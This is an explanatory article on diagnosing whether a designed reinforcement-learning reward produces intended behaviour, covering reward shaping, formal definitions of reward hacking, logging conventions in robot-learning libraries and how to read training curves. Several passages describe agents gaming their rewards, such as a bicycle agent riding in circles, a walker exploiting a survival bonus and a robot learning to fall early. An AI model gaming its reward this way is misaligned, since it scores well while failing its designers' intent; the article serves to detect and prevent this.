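# Diagnosing whether a designed reward produces the intended behaviour

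## What a designed reward is and how it can fail

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. In chess, the reward can be based on the result of the game, but for most tasks a designer has to write a formula that at best approximates what they want. Diagnosing a designed reward means working out, from the record of a training run, whether the program is learning the intended behaviour or just something that scores well on the formula.

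For example, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, trained a simulated two-legged robot, the MIT Humanoid, to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. The robot's *state* is described by 38 numbers, including the joint angles and speeds, the height and tilt of the body, which feet touch the ground, and the command. A hundred times a second, the *policy*, here a small neural network, converts these numbers into an *action*, a target angle for each of ten leg joints. The simulator then moves the robot, and the reward function produces one number for that step. An *episode* is the sequence of steps from start to stop. Here it stops early if the robot tips over, moves or spins implausibly fast, or collides with itself.

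The learning algorithm works on the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Jeon and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward that comes one second (100 steps) later counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The environment and the policy both involve chance, so training optimises the expected return J(π), which is the average return of a policy π over many episodes.

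Using that average already involves some judgements that are easy to miss. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) describes a driving task in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Many people would rank the two the other way round, though none of the three returns looks absurd by itself.

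### Reward terms and their weights

Most designed rewards are weighted sums, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with a separate term for each thing the designer cares about. The humanoid's basic reward has eight terms, but only two describe the task. The larger task term rewards progress, giving 10 points per step when the robot moves exactly at the commanded velocity, about 6 when it is off by half a metre per second, and little more than 1 when it is off by a full metre per second. The other six discourage jerky motion, heavy torques, strained joints and falling.

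A survival bonus is another common term. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that researchers often use as a test, as forward velocity plus a bonus for staying alive minus a control cost. The bonus discourages falling early in training, when the robot can do almost nothing else right. But with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step adds up to as much as 100 over a long episode. A one-off bonus of 10 for finishing the task would be small by comparison, and a policy could then do best by standing still.

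A term's weight alone is a poor guide to how much the term matters. The humanoid's energy penalty on torque has a weight of only −0.0001, but this multiplies the sum of the squared torques, so ten joints at 30 newton-metres each would lower the reward by 0.9 points per step. Jeon and colleagues add that training is sensitive to the weights and the algorithm's settings together, which makes it hard to tell what any single term contributed to the final policy.

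### The reward and the task score are different functions

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the problem of choosing a reward its standard form. They separated the reward function, which drives learning, from a fitness function, which scores the result. The name comes from evolution, where fitness is reproductive success; in engineering it is simply a task score. In the notation of a later article, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, the best reward is

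r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)],

where h is the history that results when a given agent learns with reward r in an environment drawn at random from those of interest, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. So the designer picks a reward, trains with it, scores what comes out, and prefers the reward whose trained agent scores highest. The discount factor belongs to the agent and does not enter F.

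The best reward need not be the fitness function itself, as the 2009 experiments show. An agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Many produced more fitness than the best reward built from fitness alone, and all of these penalised thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, while some rewards made freedom from thirst so valuable that the agent drank but did not eat often enough.

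A designed reward can help because the learner is limited. An agent with unlimited time and computation could discover from fitness alone that water leads to food, but a limited agent benefits from a reward that points to the connection. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, explicitly treats the choice of reward as a way to compensate for limited computation. Because fitness-based reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward never does worse than the fitness-based one in expectation. This guarantee doesn't cover the reward a designer actually finds, which may not be optimal.

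The usual practical objection to training on the task score is that it is *sparse*, meaning that it stays at zero until the agent has nearly solved the task. In DoorKey, a grid puzzle, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Wang and colleagues trained agents on it for 3,000 episodes with only the reward for completing the task, and on an 8×8 grid the agents succeeded 2.3% of the time. With intermediate rewards that a language model had written and then revised, success rose to 97.6%. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) add in *EUREKA* that a single score doesn't show why a reward worked or failed. They also cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error.

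The task score is itself only a stand-in for what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid scored on how closely it follows commanded speeds could do well with a gait that would wear out its joints in a week. Theorists usually call what the designer really wants the *true reward* and the function that the agent optimises the *proxy reward*. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, and *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) assumes that fallible designers will not solve the design problem perfectly. A good task score is therefore evidence about the true reward, but the evidence is weaker the less of the designer's intention the score covers.

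### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. It is powerful, but it is one of the easiest ways to make a reward produce unintended behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride to a goal. They rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, so the agent rode in circles around its starting point.

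Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple numerical version of the bicycle example. Four places lie in a row before the goal, each move between them gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so each round trip gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting or a time limit, riding back and forth for ever collects more reward than reaching the goal. With a time limit, the best policy would still delay reaching the goal until the last moment.

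Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to each state s, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the bicycle's row, moving forward still adds 3 to the reward, but moving back now subtracts 3. The total reward for a round trip is therefore −2, the same as before shaping.

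The general reason is that the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. In the discounted sum of F over an episode, each of them appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) for an episode of T steps. If the final potential is zero, or so far away that discounting makes it negligible, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and this depends only on where the episode began. Shaping then changes the return of every policy from that start by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also showed that, conversely, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

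The guarantee applies to the best policy, which training may never reach. A potential works best when it approximates the return still to come from each state. With a poor potential, learning can be slow even though the best policy is unchanged. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this kind of shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with different initial value estimates.

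Most shaping used in practice is not potential-based, so it lacks the guarantee. Jeon and colleagues note that most successes in robotics have used direct shaping, which rewards a desirable condition at every step it holds. Their direct height term gives up to 2 points per step for keeping the body at 0.6 metres, whether or not the robot is running well. Wang and colleagues describe the common practice of giving bonuses for subgoals, such as 0.2 for picking up a key. If the agent can collect a bonus only once, it can't gain by repeating the subgoal endlessly, but the bonus can still change which behaviour earns the most reward.

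Researchers who use potentials sometimes give up the invariance guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 1, the shaping term penalises a robot by 0.01 per step for holding a perfect posture. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting inside the shaping term could make learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 there and accepted that the invariance no longer strictly held. In their comparison, learning was only marginally faster with potential-based terms than with direct ones. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to the choice of weights, which may be the larger benefit for a designer who tunes by hand.

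### Reward hacking

When a policy gains more of the designed reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted, the result is *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be the expected return under the proxy and J₂ the expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

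J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy looks like an improvement by the proxy and is a deterioration in fact.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal. Small differences in value can matter as much as omissions. A proxy that gives 1 per room is not hackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5.

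Almost no proxy reward is safe once policies may choose at random between actions. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them rates all policies the same. The proof relies on expected return being a sum of how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, weighted by the rewards. If two reward functions meet neither condition, some shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.

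This standard is arguably too strict for practical use, since a proxy can fail it by reversing the ranking of two policies that training might never visit. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Correlated Proxies*, and they also want to exclude proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. They say hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that is optimal for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition. Given Skalse's result, it is safe to assume that almost any designed reward could be hacked. Laidlaw's definition gives a baseline, the reference policy's true return, for measuring whether a particular run is heading that way.

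### Three faults that look alike

When a robot still does not run after a day of training, it is hard to tell why. The reward may favour the wrong behaviour, as it did for the bicycle. The optimal policy under such a reward is a bad policy, so a better algorithm or longer training only brings the agent closer to it.

A reward may also be right but hard to learn from. Without shaping, Wang and colleagues' agents solved the 5×5 version of DoorKey 99.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% on the 8×8 grid. Both versions used the same kind of reward for completing the task, which was the correct thing to reward, but agents on the larger grid reached the goal too rarely to learn from it. Shaping is the natural remedy, but it can also reduce success. On LavaGap, another grid task from Wang and colleagues, rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt lowered average success from 64% to 38%.

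The remaining possibility is that the reward is adequate but the learning algorithm is failing because of a poor learning rate, too little exploration or an unlucky seed (the number that fixes a run's randomness). Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can perform very differently when the algorithm's settings change. Rewriting the reward in response may damage a sound formula.

Two comparisons help to tell these apart. One is to record an example of the intended behaviour, from a human operator or a hand-written controller, and compare its return under the designed reward with the failed policy's. If the failed policy earns more, the reward ranks the failure above the intended behaviour and needs to change. If it earns less, the reward ranks those two correctly, and the learning signal or the algorithm is the more likely cause. The other is to vary the reward and the random seed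 separately. When Wang and colleagues did this on the 8×8 DoorKey grid, success varied with a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across reward functions and 0.3 across training runs, which points to the reward. In their robot-control tasks, more of the variation came from training itself or remained unexplained, so there was less to gain from revising the reward. The experiments were small and had wide margins of error, so the contrast between the tasks is more reliable than the exact figures.

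There is no sharp line between a reward that is hard to learn from and an algorithm that is failing, because how hard a reward is to learn from depends on the algorithm. One exploration method may succeed with a sparse reward where another fails. A weak algorithm can also hide a flaw in the reward, because a reward with a loophole can look acceptable until someone improves the algorithm enough to find it.

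## Recording reward terms, episode length and the task score

The learning algorithm needs only the total reward, so a basic training log may contain a single curve, the average return. A robot that runs well can have the same average return as one that stands still to collect a survival bonus. To tell them apart, the designer needs the value of each reward term, the length of each episode, the reason it ended, and a task score that does not depend on the reward.

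Recording all this takes little code, but interpreting the numbers correctly is harder because training libraries divide and average them in different ways, often under similar labels.

### The logging procedure

The reward function should return its terms separately, as a dictionary that pairs each term's name with its value. Ma and colleagues had the language model in EUREKA write its reward functions in this form. The training program can then compute the total and keep running sums for each environment:

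```
at every step:
    terms = reward_terms(state, action, next_state)
    reward = 0
    for each name in terms:
        reward             += weight[name] * terms[name]
        raw_sum[name]      += terms[name]
        weighted_sum[name] += weight[name] * terms[name]
    length += 1

    if the episode has ended:
        save raw_sum, weighted_sum, length, reason_for_ending
        save task_score(states of this episode)
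        save reward_version, checkpoint, seed, environment_number
        set all sums and length to zero
```

The raw sums describe the behaviour, and the weighted sums show how much each term contributed to the reward. If a designer doubles the weight of an energy penalty and the robot moves exactly as before, the weighted sum doubles but the raw sum stays the same. In an example from Ma and colleagues, where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, the dictionary holds three raw values. These are multiplied by 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 in the total, so a reader of the log also needs the weights to work out each term's contribution.

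Logging the physical quantity behind a term is also useful. In the same example, the penalty on the object's angular speed is 0 up to a speed of 0.5 and jumps to about 1 just above it. It then shrinks exponentially, to 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and 0.007 at 1.5. An average penalty near zero could therefore come from an object that hardly turns or from one that spins fast. A curve of the speed would distinguish these cases, and might help the designer notice that the formula penalises fast spinning less than spinning just above 0.5.

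Episode length is ambiguous without the reason for ending, because a short episode can mean an early success or an early fall. Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.managers* documents how NVIDIA's robot-learning framework separates time-outs from terminations, but a termination may be a success or a failure. The framework also counts each named ending condition, so the designer can define separate conditions for reaching the goal, falling and colliding. The program must reset its running totals whenever an episode ends, whatever the reason. If it doesn't reset them after a time-out, the next episode starts with the old totals, and some logged episode lengths will exceed the time limit.

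The task score should be calculated outside the reward code. If both rely on the same faulty calculation of the distance to the goal, the score will repeat the reward's mistake. mjlab, a framework built on the MuJoCo simulator, has a suitable place for the score. As mjlab's *Metrics* explains, the program logs a set of unweighted measurements beside the reward terms but never adds them to the reward. The score also needs a rule for when success counts. A robot that puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off succeeds if any moment of success counts, but fails if only the final position does.

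Each entry should also identify the exact reward code and weights behind it. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for better reward functions and stores each function with the reasoning behind it, its task score and the record of its terms. When a function fails to run, the language model repairs it, and the repaired version may no longer match the original reasoning, which is a good reason to save the code that ran and not just a description of it. If the weights change during training, each entry should record the weights in use at that point.

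### Sums, rates and time steps

One simulation may run at 50 steps per second and another at 200. With the same weights, the faster one would give four times as much reward per second. Isaac Lab avoids this by multiplying each weight by the duration of a step, and mjlab's *Rewards* describes this scaling as the default. A term with weight 10 and value 1 then adds 0.2 per step at 50 steps per second and 0.05 at 200, which is 10 per second in both cases.

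According to the mjlab documentation, multiplying each reward term by the step duration makes episode totals independent of the simulation frequency. That holds for terms that accumulate steadily, but not for one-time events. A penalty for falling with a weight of −100 applies on a single step, so it subtracts 2 points from the total at 50 steps per second but only 0.5 at 200.

The program may also divide the episode's sum by something before logging it. mjlab always divides by the duration of the episode, which gives a rate per second. Isaac Lab's documentation describes an episodic sum and mentions no divisor. A simple way to find out what a program does is to make a short throwaway run with an extra term that returns 1 at every step and has a weight of 1. At 50 steps per second, with a time limit of 20 seconds, the log would show one of these results:

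| Value in the log | Episode of 1,000 steps | Episode of 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1,000 | 250 |
| Sum with time-step scaling | 20 | 5 |
| Scaled sum divided by the episode's own duration | 1 | 1 |
| Scaled sum divided by the time limit | 1 | 0.25 |

A rate together with the episode length is usually easier to interpret than a sum alone. A sum mixes quality with duration, so a mediocre gait that lasts 20 seconds can score higher than an excellent one that ends after 5. The episode length is needed because a robot that runs well for 1 second and then falls can have the same rate of progress as one that runs well for 20.

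Rates are particularly misleading when a task gives 1 on success and 0 at every other step. *Training Metrics*, from another training framework, RLinf, warns that dividing this reward by episode length makes it hard to read as performance. A success after 200 steps gives 0.005 and a success after 50 steps gives 0.02, so the logged value can quadruple while the success rate stays the same. RLinf recommends logging the success rate.

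The logged return also usually ignores discounting. RLlib, the reinforcement-learning library of the Ray software project, adds up the rewards in an episode, according to an answer in the forum thread *Meaning of episode_reward_mean*. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for surviving and a bonus of 100 for finishing at step 500. The survival reward adds 500 to the logged sum, five times as much as the bonus. But with γ = 0.99, it adds about 99 to the discounted return from the start of the episode, while the bonus adds less than 1. Recording a discounted sum for each term takes little extra computation and gives a better idea of what the algorithm is optimising.

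### Exploration noise, clipping and normalisation

During training, a policy usually adds random noise to its actions so that it tries new behaviour. The noise also changes the reward. Many robot rewards penalise the squared change from one action to the next, summed over the joints. Suppose a policy holds ten joints at constant targets, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each. The difference between two noisy actions has a variance of 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, so the average penalty over ten joints is 0.8 per step before weighting. Without noise the penalty is zero. If the noise decreases during training, the penalty will shrink even though the policy's actions before noise is added are no smoother.

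Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms, logs training and evaluation results separately. Its "rollout" values come from training episodes and describe the experience that the algorithm learned from. Its "eval" values come from separate runs of the policy, usually without exploration noise, and are a better guide to how the finished policy will behave.

Programs also often clip rewards to a fixed range. In the driving task from the previous section, a safe trip earns 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. A policy that crashes on one trip in five has an average return of −2, which is worse than staying parked. If each trip's reward arrives in one step and the program clips it to between −1 and 1, the same policy averages 0.6 and beats staying parked. As a policy learned to drive this way, a log of the clipped rewards would show it improving while its original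 return fell. The log would also understate the crashes, recording each as −1 instead of −50.

So it matters where in the program the logging happens. Stable-Baselines3 and Gymnasium, a standard interface between environments and algorithms, both record returns with a *wrapper*, a layer of code around the environment. The wrapper records the original rewards if it is inside the clipping layer and the clipped rewards if it is outside. The ALF library has an option to plot the return from clipped rewards even when the environment does not clip them.

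Normalisation typically divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, so the same behaviour can receive different values early and late in training, and the reward curve can stay flat while the robot improves. It is useful to check whether the weighted terms add up to the reward the algorithm received. If they don't, a later step has altered the reward, and the log should keep the values from before and after that step.

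### What a minimum, mean or maximum covers

A minimum can be the worst step in an episode, the worst episode in a batch, the worst of several parallel environments or the worst point in a training run, and these can be very different numbers. For example, if 990 of 1,000 simulated robots each earn a return of 10 and the other ten fall and each earn −50, the average return is 9.4. If the program logs only this average, and its lowest value was 2, at the start of training, then the minimum of the logged curve is 2 and the −50 returns do not appear in the log.

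EUREKA tracks one value for each reward term, and one for the task score, at a series of checkpoints. When many robots run in parallel, each value has to be a summary, most likely an average. If so, the minimum across checkpoints is the lowest average in the run, which for a term that improves steadily is the value at the first checkpoint. This minimum doesn't show how bad the worst episode was, so a designer who cares about rare failures has to record a minimum over episodes separately.

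Even a true minimum over episodes depends on how many episodes it covers. If a policy crashes in 1% of episodes, the chance of seeing at least one crash is about 10% in ten episodes and 63% in 100. The minimum can therefore fall just because the program ran more episodes, so minima are comparable only between samples of the same size. For rare failures, the fraction of episodes below a fixed threshold is a steadier measure.

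Reporting the highest task score across checkpoints can overstate performance. For each final reward function, Ma and colleagues ran training five times, took the highest task score among ten checkpoints in each run, and averaged the five maxima. They used the same number of checkpoints for every method, which keeps the comparison reasonably fair. But the result describes the best checkpoint rather than a typical one, and measurement noise can inflate it. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 50%, and a designer measured each on 20 episodes, the highest measured rate would average about 67%.

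Many libraries compute their statistics over a moving window of recent episodes. Stable-Baselines3 averages returns and lengths over the last 100 training episodes by default. With one environment and episodes of 1,000 steps, this window covers 100,000 steps, during which the policy may have changed a lot. If 4,000 environments run episodes of the same length that end at evenly spread times, four episodes end at every step, so the window covers only 25 steps of each environment.

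The window can also be the wrong size for the data. In *Change the episode metrics as the timeframe is a bit vague?*, a user quotes RLlib code that computes the mean, minimum and maximum return over a fixed number of episodes, and points out that if an evaluation has more episodes than the window, the earliest ones drop out of all three values. With a window of 100 and an evaluation of 200 episodes, a very bad episode in the first half would not affect any of them. If the evaluation has fewer episodes than the window, older episodes stay in, and one bad episode can keep the minimum low long after the policy has improved.

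### The finished-episode bias

Most loggers count an episode only when it ends, so environments with short episodes contribute more entries. Suppose two environments each run for 1,000 steps. In one, the robot keeps falling and completes ten 100-step episodes. In the other, it stays up for one 1,000-step episode. The mean length over the eleven finished episodes is 2,000/11, or about 182. If each environment counts equally, the mean is (100 + 1,000)/2 = 550.

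Both figures are correct. The first is an average over episodes, and the second is an average over environments, which the designer may prefer if one environment has rough ground and the other is flat. The same choice affects every other statistic. For example, if the robot always fails in the first environment and always succeeds in the second, its success rate is 9% over episodes and 50% over environments.

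The gap can also appear when training programs merge results. Ray's *MetricsLogger API* describes how RLlib first reduces values in separate parts of the program and then aggregates the reduced values. If the two environments ran in separate processes, averaging over all their episodes would give 182, while averaging the two processes' averages would give 550. Anyone who writes a custom metric for a parallel program has to decide which average it should compute.

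At the start of a run, the bias can look like learning. Suppose 1,000 environments start together, and a fixed policy gives every episode an even chance of lasting 100 or 1,000 steps. Before step 1,000, only the short episodes can finish, so the logged mean length is 100. When the long episodes start to finish, the mean jumps, although the policy has not changed.

It is therefore best to ignore the mean length until the program has run for at least one full time limit. A more reliable remedy is to evaluate a fixed checkpoint, run the same number of episodes in every environment, and wait for all of them to finish. In the example with two environments, one episode from each gives a mean of 550, and the robot that falls first counts no more than the other.

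### What robot-learning libraries record by default

The robotics frameworks record separate reward terms, whereas the general-purpose libraries mostly record totals:

| Library | What it records | How it divides or averages |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab | Each weighted term; a count for each ending condition | Sum over the episode, with time-step scaling; the documentation gives no divisor |
| mjlab | Each weighted term | Sum with time-step scaling, divided by the episode's duration |
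| Stable-Baselines3 | Total return and episode length; success rate in evaluation if the environment reports success | Training mean over the last 100 episodes |
| Ray's RLlib | Total return, with its mean, minimum and maximum | Over finished episodes, usually in a moving window |

The entry for RLlib depends on the version and settings. According to one answer in *Meaning of episode_reward_mean*, the three values cover all episodes that ended while the last batch of training data was being collected. An answer in *Episode_reward_mean that ASHA Scheduler expects not found in results* describes a moving average over the previous 100 episodes. According to both, RLlib reports no value until an episode ends, so a missing curve may only mean that the episodes are long.

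In the general-purpose libraries, designers have to log the reward terms themselves. RLlib lets them record custom values with a short function that runs during training, and it automatically computes the mean, minimum and maximum of such a value, as the thread *Custom Tensorboard Metric (episode.total_reward auto generates as mean, min, max)* shows. TorchRL, the reinforcement-learning library for PyTorch, can keep a separate episode total for each named reward, according to PyTorch's *RewardSum*.

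A designer may set a reward term's weight to zero to see how its value changes once the policy has no incentive to improve it, but some robotics frameworks don't compute terms with zero weight. The mjlab code in *task layer*, a set of notes on the framework, skips these terms, so the log contains no useful value for them. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* shows code for legged robots that deletes them before training starts. To keep tracking the quantity, the designer has to log it as a separate metric.

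Metric names and plot axes can also differ between runs. *TensorBoard Metrics*, from the aerospace control library TensorAeroSpace, lists at least four names that the library's algorithms once used for the same episode reward. Some algorithms plotted it against episodes and others against environment steps. It is safer to compare runs by steps, because a policy that survives longer gets more training data from each episode.

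Finally, the logging code may have bugs. *Termination Overcounting Caused by Missing Log Buffer Reset*, a report on Isaac Lab by the user Kyu3224, describes a run with 200 environments and seven steps per training round. One robot met an ending condition on the second step. No other environment reset during that round, but the program kept the old entry and counted it again on each of the remaining five steps. The log therefore showed 6/7, or 0.857, instead of 1/7, or 0.143. The reward terms pass through the same log, so old values could distort their averages too. This is one user's report on one version of the software, but the bug is easy to check for by causing a single termination on purpose and seeing whether the log counts it once. The correct value of 0.143 is the average number of terminations per step across all 200 environments, which a reader could easily mistake for a 14% chance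 of falling.

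## Reading the curves for stalled or unstable learning

The designer can look for signs of trouble in the logged curves of reward terms, episode lengths and task score, but most of these signs have more than one explanation. For example, a collision penalty that stays at zero for a whole run may mean that the robot has learned to avoid obstacles, or that it has never moved. It therefore helps to consider a rival explanation for each pattern, and a test that would distinguish the two.

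| Pattern | Likely cause | Rival explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term stays flat | The policy never reaches the states where the term changes | The policy already satisfies the term, or the formula has saturated | Plot the physical quantity behind the term, then train on that term alone |
| One term is far larger than the rest | Its weight or units drown out the other terms | The term is large but nearly the same in every episode, so it has little effect on learning | Compare how much each weighted term varies between episodes, then retrain with the large term scaled down |
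| The gap between minimum and maximum widens | The policy succeeds from some starting conditions and fails from others | Each batch contains more episodes than before | Evaluate every checkpoint on the same number of episodes and plot a histogram |
| The return collapses late in training | The updates are too large, or the policy has stopped exploring | The environment has become harder, for example because the program moved to a harder level | Run an older checkpoint in the current environment; if it still does well, retrain from it with smaller updates |
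| Two terms rise and fall in turn | The terms call for incompatible behaviour | The mix of tasks changes from batch to batch | Evaluate on a fixed set of tasks, then compare the directions in which the two terms push the policy |
| Episodes get shorter while the return rises | The policy finishes the task sooner | The policy fails early to escape penalties | Count the reasons for ending |

A return that rises while the task score stays flat points to reward hacking rather than stalled learning.

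### Flat terms and oversized terms

In EUREKA, Ma and colleagues instruct the language model to assume that the algorithm cannot optimise a reward term as written if its values stay nearly identical throughout training. They suggest changing the term's scale, rewriting it or discarding it. This is a reasonable default for a term that should be improving, but a term can also stay flat because it is working. If a collision penalty stays at zero because it deters collisions, discarding it may cause them.

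A reward term is saturated when it barely changes as the quantity it measures changes. One term in EUREKA's robot-hand reward is exp(−10d), where d is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. If distances are in metres, the term is 0.00005 at 1 metre and 0.007 at half a metre, so the hand could cover half the distance while the curve stays near zero, before rising to 0.37 at 10 centimetres. With a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 10, the term would already be 0.95 at half a metre, and a designer could easily think the hand had reached the object. In both cases, a plot of the distance itself would show how close the hand was.

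If the quantity really isn't changing, the designer can place the robot in a state where the term should give a reward, for example with the object already in its grip. If the term's value doesn't change, the code or the formula is wrong. If it does, the designer can train a policy on that term alone. If the policy can raise the term alone but not as part of the full reward, the other terms probably outweigh it. If it can't raise the term even alone, it probably isn't exploring far enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models, similarly lists whether the task is reachable as a first check when the solve rate stays flat although the reward isn't zero.

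Ma and colleagues advise rewriting the whole reward function if the success rate is always near zero, but that may discard useful parts. Gao and colleagues observe that in complex control tasks the first reward functions often score nearly zero, so the score is little help in identifying the promising ones. The individual reward terms can help with this. If a robot gets steadily closer to a door handle but never opens the door, the approach term is working and the problem lies in what comes after the approach.

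Ma and colleagues also tell the model to rescale any term that is much larger than the others. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step for a simulated two-legged walker. The bonus of 1 gave the best results. Without a bonus, the basic walking gait was too hard to discover, and with a bonus of 5 the algorithm exploited the bonus and neglected the other terms. Size is only a first clue, though, because a large term affects decisions only if different actions change it.

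### Widening gaps, late collapse and oscillation

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that monitors training runs and warns of likely faults. One of its checks is based on the assumption that returns vary widely at first, when the policy acts mostly at random, and less as its behaviour settles. The check triggers a warning if the spread is still changing quickly in the last fifth of the episodes.

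This assumption doesn't suit every task. If an episode scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the policy succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of the score is √(p(1−p)). This is zero when the policy always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at 0.5 when it succeeds half the time. The spread in a healthy run therefore grows until the success rate reaches 50%. A wide spread is more worrying when the mean has levelled off. The designer can then group the episodes by starting condition, which might show that the robot walks well on flat ground but falls on every staircase.

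A run can collapse late even when the reward has worked well until then. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies tasks in which the reward changes abruptly. One of the algorithms it tests is an actor-critic method, which learns a policy together with a forecast of future reward. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, all three runs improved, then dropped to nearly zero reward and stayed there. With 10⁻⁷, the collapse came much earlier. With 10⁻⁹, learning was slow and no run collapsed within 500 rounds of training, though they might have done so later. The proposed explanation is that once a policy reaches a region where every outcome gets zero reward, its samples no longer show how to improve. If this is right, the learning rate and the shape of the reward both contribute to the collapse, and either smaller updates or a smoother reward might help.

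*Entropy*, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, can give an earlier warning than the return. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) describes a run in which an agent for a cybersecurity task became overconfident while its performance was still improving. Its performance then collapsed and did not recover. This is one example, so the order of events may differ in other runs. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related problem in PPO, a widely used algorithm for training robots. It links the random variation in the policy's actions, which can shrink too early, to the network's declining ability to learn. This might explain why some runs do not recover after a collapse.

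Oscillation often comes from terms that pull in different directions, such as a reward for speed and a penalty for energy. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) adapts PPO to compute a separate gradient for each term. The gradient is the direction in which the policy's parameters should move to raise that term fastest. A designer can compare two gradients g₁ and g₂ by the cosine of the angle between them,

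cos θ = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|),

which is 1 when they agree completely and −1 when they are opposed.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for the speed term and (−0.8, 0.6) for the energy term. The cosine between them is −0.8. A small step along their sum, (0.2, 0.6), still improves both terms, but each by only a fifth as much as a step along its own gradient. If the designer doubles the weight on speed, the sum becomes (1.2, 0.6), and the step makes the energy term worse. Later in training, the steps may instead improve energy and worsen speed, and the two curves will swing in opposite directions.

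The same swings can appear without any conflict. If the program picks target speeds at random, a batch with many fast targets will show more distance covered and more energy used, even if the policy hasn't changed. Using a fixed set of target speeds removes this effect.

### Episode length and early termination

Whether a longer episode is better depends on the task. EUREKA's task score for balancing a pole on a cart is the episode's duration. For an agent that has to reach a goal, a shorter episode is better, provided it ends at the goal.

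*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that episode length can be misleading. It reports tests of GAIL, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations, on grid puzzles. When rewards could only be positive, agents earned more reward with every extra step, so episodes always reached the time limit and the agents failed to learn the tasks. Negative rewards worked well in DoorKey, where the only way to end an episode early was to finish the task. In GoToDoor, which has several ending conditions, negative rewards gave shorter episodes than neutral rewards but also a lower success rate.

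Designed rewards can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a robot should walk to a goal quickly, so the designer gives −1 per step, −10 for falling and a limit of 200 steps. A robot that falls at step 5 has a return of −5 − 10 = −15, one that reaches the goal in 50 steps gets −50, and one that stays upright until the limit gets −200. The policy therefore learns to fall. Discounting with γ = 0.99 doesn't change this ranking, since the returns become about −14.5 for falling, −39.5 for reaching the goal and −86.6 for staying upright.

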